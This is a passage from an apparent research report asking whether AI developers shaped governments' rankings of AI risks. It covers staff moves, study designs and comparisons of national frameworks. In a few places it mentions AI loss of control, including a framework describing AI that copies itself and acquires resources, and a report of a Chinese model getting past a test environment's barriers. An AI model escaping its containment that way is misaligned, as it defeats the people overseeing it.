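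| Professional profiles | Job titles and dates for large numbers of people | Many intelligence officers, and anything a person prefers to leave out |
| News reports | Moves that no register covers | Most ordinary hires |

News reports also need checking, because they can misstate the government posts people held. The Information's report on OpenAI hiring George Osborne, a former UK chancellor, calls Nick Clegg a former prime minister, but Clegg was deputy prime minister. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) makes the same error about Osborne.

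Changes in rules and record-keeping can look like changes in behaviour. The UK's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former ministers and senior officials on new jobs, closed on 12 October 2025. Some of its last letters are on the Civil Service Commission's website (for example, *Petitgas, Franck*), so a researcher who collected only ACOBA's own pages would see a false drop in moves. In the US, *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets “revolving door” restrictions lapse* (Headley, 2026) reports that the president had promised to ban officials from joining companies they regulated but let some existing limits expire. Other limits remain in federal law. If more officials join AI companies after that, looser rules may be part of the reason.

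### What studies of lobbyists and patent examiners found

The most persuasive studies of the revolving door use events that the people involved didn't choose. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, asked whether former congressional staff earn money as lobbyists because of their contacts or their ability. They used the reports that US lobbying firms had to file every six months from 1998 to 2008, and matched the lobbyists' names with career directories and Congress's published staff pay records. They then measured how lobbyists' revenue changed when the politicians they had once worked for left Congress, which removes most of the value of the contact without changing the lobbyist's ability.

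Their model is:

R_it = α_i + βP_it + θX_it + γ_tpc + ε_it

R_it is the logarithm of the revenue lobbyist i generated in half-year t, and P_it is the number of serving politicians the lobbyist used to work for. The term α_i captures the lobbyist's fixed traits, such as talent, and X_it captures experience. The term γ_tpc captures changes over time shared by lobbyists with ties to the same party and chamber, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β therefore compares the same lobbyist's revenue with and without the contact, relative to lobbyists who kept theirs.

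Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue on average when that senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. Revenue had not been falling beforehand, and it was still about 20% down three years later. The loss reached 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee, but the study detected no loss for lobbyists whose politicians had sat on none of the most powerful committees. Clients were evidently paying for access to powerful people, though the researchers say they have no direct evidence on whether clients got the policies they wanted.

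Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied officials' own decisions in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*. They linked more than a million US patent applications to the government examiners who handled them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. These firms represent inventors before the patent office and pay far better than it does. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

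An examiner may simply have liked a certain firm's work and then gone to work there, so Tabakovic and Wollmann checked several other patterns:

- Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might also have hoped to find a job.
- The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring.
- Examiners who later left for firms were more generous to firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the patent office were not.
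- Later patents cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

The hope of a later job explains all of this better than personal taste does. But Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone struck a deal, and they note that studies of other agencies have tended to find the opposite. Research on bank examiners found little sign of capture. Law firms that defend companies against the US financial regulator hire its tougher prosecutors, so a record of strictness can make an official more employable.

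### Using the same designs for AI

For AI, a researcher could compare an office's documents before and after it hired someone from a developer, and compare that change with the change in similar offices that made no such hire:

effect of the hire = (after − before, office with the hire) − (after − before, offices without)

Suppose misuse accounts for 50% of an office's risk passages in the year before it hires a developer's policy adviser and 65% in the year after. In similar offices that made no such hire, the share rises from 48% to 58%. The increase is 15 points in the first office and 10 in the others, so the hire explains at most about 5 points. A researcher who looked only at the first office would attribute all 15 points to the adviser.

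Governments don't hire at random, however. An office that has just decided to work on biological weapons will look for someone who has tested models for that danger, and may well find that person at a developer, in which case the decision caused the hire. Documents from several years before the hire can reveal this, because the office's priorities would already have been changing. In the same way, a fall in lobbyists' revenue that began before their senators left would suggest a cause other than the departures.

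The larger obstacle is the small number of offices. Patent examiners decide thousands of applications, but only a few agencies write about the dangers of advanced AI. One way to allow for this is to pretend, in turn, that each comparison office made the hire, and check how often the estimated effect is as large as the one for the office that did. With nine comparison offices, a hire that had no effect would still have a one in ten chance of appearing to have the largest. The offices also share drafts and read one another's work, so a framing that reaches one can spread to the rest and hide the hire's effect.

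Departures that a company did not arrange are better evidence. The UK election of July 2024 and the change of US president in January 2025 removed many officials on dates that had nothing to do with AI. A researcher could take companies whose policy staff had worked for some of those officials and check whether they then got fewer meetings, or had less of their wording appear in official texts, than companies whose contacts kept their posts.

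### Officials who joined AI companies

The largest count in AI comes from *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a US watchdog group. On 3 August, it listed 98 former senior officials who had gone to companies in the AI industry. The group judged seniority by people's titles and the scope of their work, and checked their careers against biographies and government records. Its broad definition of the industry covers developers, chip makers, defence firms, lobby groups, consultancies with AI clients, and investors that prominently back AI start-ups.

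The number of former Biden officials known to have joined the AI industry rose from 98 to more than 100 by 12 August. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta, so OpenAI and Anthropic account for about a third. Many of the people named had worked on defence, chips or foreign policy, and one of the Meta hires now manages a child safety project. Only a fraction of the original 98 can have had much say in which AI dangers the Biden administration put first.

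The group says openly that it wants a future Democratic administration to "not be staffed with high-level revolvers from AI industry firms". That aim doesn't make the count wrong, and anyone can check the names, but it did affect the method. The researchers searched for former officials at AI companies, so their count leaves out officials who didn't move to one.

Calculating the share of officials who joined AI companies requires the total number of officials as well as the number who joined. *Revolving Congress*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, reported that 86 of 198 members of Congress who left between 1998 and 2004 became registered lobbyists, or 43%. The AI tracker has no equivalent total. Its 98 people would be about 10% of senior Biden officials if there were 1,000 of them, but about 2.5% if there were 4,000, roughly the number of political appointees in a US administration.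 It would also help to know what share went to banks, law firms or universities, and how many officials joined AI companies after Trump's first term. Without these figures, nobody can say whether AI companies hired unusually many.

Timing limits what the list could explain. Officials who left with Biden had no part in setting the priorities that the Trump administration announced in 2025, and probably few of them had friends among its appointees. The important period for the critics' claim is 2023 and 2024, when these officials were still in office and might have been thinking about their next jobs, but the tracker doesn't cover what they did then.

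#### Sunak, Booth-Smith and Osborne

UK records contain more detail on individuals. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) covers Rishi Sunak's appointment as a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee called the former prime minister "the driving force" behind the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and noted that he launched the UK's AI Safety Institute. Apart from possible encounters at large events, he had met Anthropic only once, in a May 2023 group meeting that included its chief executive. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. Sunak told the committee that Anthropic approached him after he had stopped being leader of the opposition, and he said he would give his pay to charity.

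His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, took a full-time job in Anthropic's external affairs team. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on that appointment, he attended the same May 2023 meeting as an observer, didn't speak, and later applied for a post the company had advertised.

In both letters, the committee considered whether the job could look like a reward and thought it unlikely. It relied on what the applicants and the Cabinet Office told it, and did not ask where the two men got their ideas about AI risk. The meeting they both attended is more relevant to that question, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also present and it took place about six months before the summit. Minutes or briefing papers might show whether the companies changed anyone's mind. The later jobs at Anthropic are little help, since the other two companies had the same chance to persuade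 Sunak and hired neither man.

The committee told both men that they should not lobby the UK government for Anthropic until two years after leaving office. Those limits ended around July 2026. UK departments publish lists of ministers' meetings, so a researcher could check whether Anthropic got more meetings than its competitors from that summer on. Any change may be small, because Sunak sits in the House of Commons and Booth-Smith in the House of Lords, and each house has its own ban on paid lobbying.

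Osborne left the government in 2016, long before ministers were ranking the dangers of chatbots, so his move can't show how the UK set its AI risk priorities. It may affect what other governments hear, because he heads OpenAI for Countries and, The Information reports, will work with governments on computing capacity, training, public services, and safety and cybersecurity standards. He left too long ago for the committee's two-year conditions to apply, so a dataset built only from its letters would omit him.

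### Four readings of a hire

An official may join a developer because the two shared an interest, because the company needed the official's expertise, because it picked someone who already agreed with it, or because the official had been hoping for the job all along. The patent study suggests how to tell these explanations apart.

| Reading | What a researcher would expect |
|---|---|
| Shared interest | The official backed the company where both gained from a policy and opposed it elsewhere, whether or not it was hiring |
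| Needed expertise | Companies choose people for their skills, including some who were hard on them, and the new duties resemble the old |
| Selection of like-minded people | The official held the company's views years before the move, and they changed little in the last months in office |
| Hope of a later job | The official grew friendlier as the departure came closer, above all when companies were recruiting, and also towards competitors that might have made an offer |

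Expertise is enough to explain why AI companies hired many of the security officials. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting to protect themselves from foreign spies. The Revolving Door Project's own examples include Katrina Mulligan, a former defence official who now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Companies that want government contracts need people who know how the government buys things. The Project objects that qualified people can find jobs outside AI. That is true, but an official who specialises in AI would have fewer reasons to look elsewhere.

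These hires could also carry influence from government to industry, the opposite of what critics describe. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council and later joined Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast. If Anthropic's documents gave more space to weapons and foreign adversaries after he and his colleagues arrived, and competitors' documents didn't, that would be evidence that former officials shaped the company's framing. A study that dated only the government's documents would wrongly attribute the resulting agreement to industry influence.

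Dean Ball's move is harder to interpret. He helped write the US AI Action Plan at the White House in 2025, returned to a think tank, and joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026. His team there will work on catastrophic risk, among other subjects, according to Exame's *OpenAI contrata lenda do Google e ex-assessor de IA de Trump* (2026). The Plan gave OpenAI some of what it wanted, but it also gave Anthropic and Meta some of what they wanted, and Ball left the government about a year before he took the job. He had also written publicly about AI policy before he entered the White House. If the passages he worked on match those earlier writings, OpenAI more likely hired him for views he already held than because he had shaped the passages in the hope of a job.

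### People who came from the industry

Moves into government fit the critics' claim most directly, and the clearest recent cases involve investors. According to the Revolving Door Project, the venture capitalist David Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026. Common Dreams' *Who Are the Biggest AI Villains?* lists three people from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz who took posts under Trump. One, Sriram Krishnan, advised on AI policy, and the other two went to the health department and the federal personnel office.

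Companies commented on the Action Plan after the White House had set its goal of AI dominance, so their comments can't be the source of that goal, but advisers appointed from the industry could be. The president's order that set the goal also assigned Sacks's office to help write the plan. A researcher would need to know whether Trump's team wanted dominance before it recruited Sacks, since presidents tend to appoint people who share their views.

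An investor's framing also differs from a developer's. Andreessen Horowitz profits from many small companies that a testing regime might burden, whereas Anthropic had asked for required tests. If investors' staff carried a framing into the White House, coding them as "industry" in a dataset would attribute it to the wrong companies.

#### Paul Christiano and the employer's framing

Critics usually assume that former employees of a developer bring its framing with them. Christiano's career is a good test of that assumption. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded a non-profit in the same field. Financial News reports that he was also involved with the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, and that he left the trust in 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. He stayed when the institute became CAISI.

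On 9 September 2026 he joined a board at OpenAI, but reports differ on which one. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) puts him on the boards of both the company and the non-profit foundation that controls it. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a member of its own board and its safety and security committee, and a non-voting observer on the company's board. The foundation's account is more likely to be right because it made the appointment, and Raj gives the same account in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. The foundation also lists him as a current senior adviser at CAISI who will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of a model. He therefore holds both posts at once, but a dataset of departures and arrivals would record a move from one to the other.

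It isn't clear which employer's framing Christiano could have brought to the institute, since he had ties to two competitors. His stated priorities also differ from those critics expect. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable. If he carried any framing into government, it was probably concern about the developers' own systems.

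Yet the institute's main guidance moved no closer to that concern while he was there. Both drafts of the guidance, on dual-use models, came out after he joined in April 2024, and both dealt only with deliberate misuse. Officials above him may have chosen the subject before he arrived. He may also have had nothing to do with the text, or he may have become more worried since, as he writes that he "now" believes the danger is near. For these reasons, one person's views are a poor guide to what an institution will publish.

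Other researchers have left developers over disagreements with them. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and accused it of neglecting "safety culture and processes" (Fortune, 2024). Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because, Raj reports, he thought it and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. A government could end up ranking loss of control higher after recruiting people like these, and might rank it lower after recruiting a company's lobbyists.

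A dataset should therefore record each person's team, their stated reasons for leaving, and what they wrote about risk before the move. Suppose one office hires a dissenting safety researcher, and the share of its risk passages about loss of control rises by 10 points. Another hires a company's policy adviser, and the share falls by 10 points. The average effect of hiring from a developer is zero, even though both hires substantially changed their office's priorities.

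### Fellows whose salaries philanthropists pay

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies, who are neither company staff nor ordinary officials. They don't lobby in the legal sense, so they don't appear in lobbying registers, and a researcher has to collect their names, host offices and dates from the fellowship programmes.

The funder, Open Philanthropy, has different priorities from a developer. It has long supported work on catastrophic risks, including engineered pathogens and uncontrollable AI. If fellows brought those priorities with them, their offices' documents should give more space to misuse and loss of control, and less to discrimination or jobs. That would be third-party influence, and it would work against a developer that wanted officials to ignore the dangers of its own systems. A dataset should use a separate column for the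 early investment in Anthropic by Open Philanthropy's main funder, because otherwise every fellow would count as an Anthropic hire. If fellows sided with Anthropic where it disagreed with other safety groups, for example on how strict a testing law should be, that would be some evidence that the investment matters.

Offices that ask for an AI fellow probably cared about AI already. It would be fairer to compare offices that received a fellow with offices that asked for one and didn't get one, if the programmes would share their records. Fellows paid by other funders, in similar offices, could show whether the effect comes from who funds the fellow or just from having an extra member of staff.

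Fellowships have an advantage over ordinary hires because they usually end on a date fixed at the start, so an office's changing interests can't explain when the fellow leaves. If loss of control disappears from the office's documents soon afterward, the fellow was probably responsible for including it. If it stays, either the fellow persuaded colleagues or they already considered it a risk, and only what they wrote before the fellow came could show which.

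## Do governments with fewer ties to US developers rank the risks differently?

The critics' claim is about whole governments, so a researcher can test it by comparing them. If developers taught officials to put misuse ahead of loss of control, governments that seldom deal with those developers should rank the two risks differently. The researcher can measure each government's exposure, meaning its contact with US AI developers and its dependence on them, and compare that with the risks its documents put first.

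If governments with few ties to US developers rank the risks in the same order as other governments, US lobbying can't be the only source of that order. A different ranking would fit the critics' claim, but other differences between the two groups, such as wealth or military alliances, could also explain it.

### How to measure exposure

| Measure | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
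| Lobbying spending | US lobbying registers; the EU's Transparency Register | Totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and many countries have no register |
| Ministers' meetings | Lists from UK departments and the European Commission | A government that publishes nothing looks unexposed |
| Agreements with developers | Announcements by companies and testing institutes | A vague memorandum counts the same as early access to a model |
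| Company offices | Company announcements | Companies often choose places with many customers or friendly officials |
| Reliance on US models | Procurement records, surveys of users | Officials can use a model without hearing its developer's views on policy |
| Staff ties | Financial disclosures, professional profiles | Most moves have nothing to do with risk policy |

*Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024) compares lobbying by Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and draws on interviews with policymakers in the Council, where member governments negotiate. The thesis can help measure exposure to industry lobbying, but it can't show whether that exposure matters, because Padeiro assumes from the start that lobbying influenced the Act. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

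If a researcher combines the measures into one index, the result depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose ministers in country A met US developers 40 times last year, and US models handle 20% of the government's AI work. In country B, ministers met US developers five times, but US models handle 80% of the work. If each measure is scaled so that the higher country scores 1, A scores 1 for contact and 0.25 for reliance, and B scores 0.125 and 1. With equal weights, A is more exposed, with an average of 0.63 against B's 0.56. If reliance counts twice as much as contact, B is more exposed, with 0.71 against A's 0.50.

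Contact and reliance also affect governments differently. A minister who meets executives may adopt their description of the danger, while a ministry that depends on a company's model may avoid rules that would annoy the company. The researcher should therefore report measures of contact and reliance separately, using data from before officials began drafting.

US developers can affect what a government's officials worry about by building a dangerous model, even without any contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so China scores close to zero on most of these measures of exposure. Yet China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human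 control*.

### Coding the documents on one scale

National documents differ in length, legal force and purpose, so word counts would not be a fair way to compare them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades how fully a policy deals with each kind of risk, from no consideration, to a mention without detail, to a comprehensive framework. Its categories are ethical, technical, societal and governance risks, so it doesn't separate misuse from loss of control. A researcher can still apply a similar scale to the codebook described earlier.

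The table uses four grades. A danger is "leading" if officials put it first or built the document around it, "detailed" if they gave it its own section, programme or duties, and "mentioned" if they named it and did little more. The grades are rough, and a second coder might move several by one step.

| Government and text | Ties to US developers | Misuse | Loss of control | Social harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
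| US: AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Highest | Detailed: tests for cyber and weapons risks, screening of DNA orders | Mentioned: research on controlling AI systems | Mentioned: retraining for workers; bias and misinformation played down |
| UK: AI Security Institute's remit and research agenda, 2025 | High | Leading | Detailed: research on autonomous systems | Mentioned: bias and free speech left out of the remit |
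| EU: AI Act, 2024, and Code of Practice, 2025 | High | Detailed: two of the Code's four compulsory risks | Detailed: one of the four | Leading: rules on uses that threaten people's rights |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Very low | Detailed | Detailed: a governing principle and an appendix on AI agents | Detailed: a separate class of risks |
| India: AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Medium | Detailed: first on the list of risks | Mentioned: on the same list | Detailed: bias and harm to vulnerable groups |
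| South Korea: AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Medium | Absent as a main heading | Absent as a main heading; general safety duties for the largest models | Leading, together with accidents |

The South Korean law is organised around the uses of AI. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary comparing the Korean, Chinese and US approaches, lists energy, health care, nuclear power, hiring, lending, transport and education among the law's ten "high-impact" areas. It describes the US debate in September 2026 as centred on the abilities of the most powerful models, with members of Congress discussing audits of developers, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence.

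The documents therefore need to have been published close together. The US plan came out 14 months before China's latest framework, so a danger that officials everywhere discovered in between would look like a difference between the two countries. China's second framework, from September 2025, is a fairer comparison for the US plan.

The codebook has to classify passages by meaning, because officials use the phrase "loss of control" for several different things. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) uses it for AI systems in fields such as traffic and finance that fail after improper use or an outside attack, which belongs under accidents or misuse. The second version uses it for knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons getting into the wrong hands, which is misuse. A keyword search would count both as loss of control. It would also miss the first version's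 passage about an AI trying to seize control from humans, which has the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future".

Working from summaries causes other errors. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* wrongly states that the first version of the framework had a class of indirect risks that includes job losses and the electricity used by data centres. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by the European standards expert posted to China, correctly lists this class as an addition in the second version.

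### China's three frameworks

China is the most useful case because its government has little direct contact with US developers. Its AI risk framework comes from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a cybersecurity standards body under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The committee has published a new version every September since 2024.

The first version lists 26 risks, sorted by origin. Flaws in the technology come first, followed by risks from its use, so the order doesn't show what the drafters feared most. Discrimination is second, cyberattacks are 17th, the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons is 21st, and uncontrollable AI is last. The countermeasures are a better guide. For weapons, the drafters told developers to keep sensitive data out of training and to trace how customers end up using their systems.

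The second version gave much more attention to loss of control. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that TC260 added a governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe an appendix that lists human control first, and a recommendation for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. The drafters also wrote more about weapons and warned that openly released models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

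TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with automated cyberattacks, then turns to AI that improves itself and the possibility that its speed and direction could exceed what people can foresee and control. An appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, runs to 14 pages in the English text. OhmyNews notes that TC260 lists supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in AI. The first version already included that concern, which would fall under foreign competition in the codebook.

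These documents are guidance, and China's binding rules reflect different priorities. Sheehan and Singer write that the main motive for those rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. A researcher who coded only the frameworks would probably overstate how much weight Chinese officials give to weapons and runaway systems. Those priorities may be changing. The Standard reports that three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents in a policy issued in May 2026, and that officials have started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

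The frameworks might also be written for foreign readers. TC260 published official English translations, and the third version appeared shortly before talks between the Chinese and US presidents. Sheehan and Singer considered this possibility for the second version and judged that its audience was primarily domestic, partly because TC260 released it at a national cybersecurity event and the first version had already led to new Chinese standards.

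### What the pattern supports

Chinese officials listed both weapons misuse and loss of control without OpenAI or Anthropic lobbying them, so lobbying by US developers isn't necessary to produce either priority. This makes it hard to defend the strongest version of the critics' claim, that officials would not have worried about misuse unless developers had told them to. A weaker version could still be true, because US and Chinese officials could have arrived at the same list in different ways, and developers could have affected how much space US officials gave to each danger or what they asked companies to do about it.

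The critics can point out that the US, where developers have the most access, gives misuse far more room than loss of control, while China gives loss of control its own governing principle. But the UK and the EU, where US companies also have good access, have kept loss of control as a subject of research or a compulsory risk. The UK institute's tests can at least reveal loss-of-control behaviour. The Standard reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got past the barriers of one of the institute's test environments in August 2026, although a test of hacking skills could have revealed the same thing.

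The governments differ most over social harms. The US and the UK both dropped work on bias in 2025, while the EU, China and India kept it. If developers had anything to gain from shorter lists of risks, their influence is more likely to show up here than in the choice between misuse and loss of control. The EU fits that explanation poorly too, since lawmakers there built the AI Act around people's rights despite heavy lobbying by companies. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) attributes this to the European Parliament, which insisted on combining fundamental rights with the original product-safety approach.

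Governments with few resources show a different pattern. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) examined national AI strategies in Africa and found that officials presented AI primarily as a way to develop and generally treated risk as secondary. When they discussed safety, they focused on near-term harms. Nigeria's strategy ties AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's ties it to becoming a hub for the continent.

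Governments that developers lobby less also worry less about misuse, which fits the critics' argument, but these countries differ from the US in many other ways that could also explain the pattern. A government that fears missing out on AI will write about investment, and one without a large biodefence programme has fewer officials whose job is to think about engineered pathogens. Many African governments also depend on foreign models and cloud services, so they count as unexposed only if the researcher measures contact with developers and ignores this dependence.

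US states share a country, a language and an AI industry, so they help to separate the effect of exposure to industry framing from the effect of official responsibilities. *Regulating AI* (2026) coded the reports of state legislative committees on AI and compared them with academic research on how people use computers. Only 13% of the committee reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research papers. None discussed AI that pursues its own goals, compared with 48% of the papers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports, close to its share in the research.

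US state legislators work in the most heavily lobbied country in the world, yet their committee reports rarely mention misuse or loss of control. They oversee schools, insurance and hiring, not armies or intelligence services, which suggests that the risks officials name depend a lot on their jobs. However, developers may talk to state legislators about other things, and committee reports aren't laws. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, covers loss of control.

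Comparisons between governments would be more convincing if they also used expert opinion as a benchmark, since it shows how officials might rank the risks if they followed only the research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists and could serve this purpose, but one of its categories combines mass harm caused by malicious people, misaligned systems and ordinary failures, so it can't be used to rank misuse against loss of control directly.

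National news coverage could also explain why governments rank AI risks differently. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) studied how coverage of AI risks varies between countries. It found that malicious use was the second most common kind of risk in its news articles, compared with third in a large collection of academic papers. Officials who relied only on the news would therefore read a good deal about misuse. If differences in official rankings follow differences in national coverage, less is left to explain by lobbying of officials, though companies also try to influence the press.

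### How ideas spread between governments

The comparison works best if governments ranked the risks independently, which they clearly didn't. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the US, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit. The declaration named "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of risk. A recital in the EU's AI Act, agreed the next month, contains the same words and attributes them to "international approaches".

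Countries can sign a declaration without adopting its order of priorities. Nigeria's AI strategy, published after the declaration, still puts development first, and South Korea's law doesn't use either risk as a main heading. But the declaration gave officials in very different countries a common vocabulary, so a coder who finds both risks in their documents may only be detecting that those countries attended the summit.

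Governments may also describe AI risks in similar terms because they draw on the International AI Safety Report. Liu and Yuan (2026) write in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* that more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations compiled the latest edition. The 2025 edition grouped risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and India's guidelines later that year used "malicious uses" and "systemic risks" as headings. Testing institutes in the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and elsewhere also study the same dangers because they run joint tests.

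China takes part in some of these exchanges. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from Tsinghua University's institute AIR, describes five meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023. The first took place 11 months before TC260's first framework. At the London meeting in April 2026, the scientists signed a statement warning that groups with limited skills might master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

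In February 2026, researchers at another Tsinghua centre discussed misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and a Swiss mediation group. The next month they published a collection of papers on the subject, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026). CAICT, a state research institute, had already written in its report on governing AI risks, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), that it drew widely on other economies' experience and that views of AI risk were converging worldwide.

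China's government therefore has few ties to US developers but many to the wider debate they take part in. The first framework describes uncontrollable AI as acquiring outside resources and copying itself. GPT-4's system card, published in March 2023, had described a test for the same two abilities. The Chinese drafters may have read it, or they may have taken the idea from scientists who had worried about such behaviour for years. Searching Chinese policy documents from before March 2023 for the two abilities together would help show which is more likely.

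There is also evidence that Chinese officials had a related concern of their own. China's 2017 national AI plan called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used almost exactly these words and said that China had "noted recent remarks by some in the US AI industry", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But "controllable" is a broad term in Chinese policy and can mean control by the state or by domestic suppliers, so its use in 2017 doesn't show that officials feared a system turning against people.

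Copying between governments can hide developer influence as well as create a false appearance of it. If developers persuaded British officials and other governments then borrowed the UK's list, the borrowers would share the developers' framing without having met them. A researcher would find no link between contact with developers and risk priorities, and would wrongly conclude that developers had no effect. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can date each idea's first appearance in each country and check which governments had attended which summits or joined which testing exercises by then.

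Governments also borrow laws from each other. Chun and colleagues give the example of the Philippines, which took the right to be forgotten from EU data protection law. South Korea's high-impact areas overlap with the high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. If Korean lawmakers borrowed that structure, the absence of misuse as a main heading reflects what they copied and is weak evidence about US developers' access in Seoul.

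### Domestic developers with the same interests

A government without ties to US developers may have close ties to its own developers. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of TC260's second framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of the third framework, reports that TC260 again brought in companies along with research institutes. In TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the secure use of AI, six of the 22 organisations named as drafters are technology companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant. Public records do not show US developers having a comparable role in the AI Action Plan.

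Many Chinese developers publish open models and so have an interest in them. TC260's second framework acknowledges that criminals could adapt such models, but its only remedy is one sentence about strengthening assessments, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. A weak remedy would have suited both the developers on the drafting team and the government, which has generally supported open models. Only drafts or minutes could show whether anyone proposed a stronger one.

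In France, President Macron openly lobbied for exemptions from the AI Act for open-source developers such as Mistral, as Chun and colleagues recount. In South Korea, the developer NAVER's safety framework divides the harms "that many people voice concern over" into loss of control and misuse, the same two categories that dominate the US debate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this passage and criticises NAVER for citing no literature to support the choice. NAVER may have taken the categories from US companies' documents, the summits or the press.

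A fair test should record a government's ties to all AI developers, listing domestic and US companies separately. If governments with strong domestic developers and few US ties also neglect risks from the systems themselves, that would suggest developers have influence whatever their nationality. China's growing attention to loss of control, in text its own companies helped draft, is evidence against that idea.

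### Why a handful of governments can't settle it

Few governments have published detailed rankings of AI risks. Suppose a researcher ranks eight of them by exposure and by the share of their risk passages that concern misuse, with 1 as the highest in each ranking.

| Government | Exposure rank | Misuse rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
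| D | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| G | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| H | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two orders match, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a government's two ranks and n is the number of governments. The squared differences add up to 30, so the correlation between exposure and a focus on misuse is ρ = 1 − 180/504, or about 0.64. Even if the two were unrelated, eight governments would show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in ten.

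A single decision about one country can also determine whether the result supports the critics. Government G has little exposure but writes a lot about misuse, as China does. If the researcher leaves it out because its documents are hard to compare, the correlation rises to 0.86, a value that would occur by chance only about one time in 40. If coders instead reread government H's passages on network failures, decide they are about hackers, and move H from eighth to third for misuse, the correlation falls to 0.26.

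Copying between governments makes the sample effectively smaller still. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in 1888 to a study that counted societies as separate cases when they might have borrowed customs from one another. If three of the eight governments copied their lists from a fourth, the researcher has about five independent cases. With five cases, only a perfect match between the two orders would pass the usual 5% significance test.

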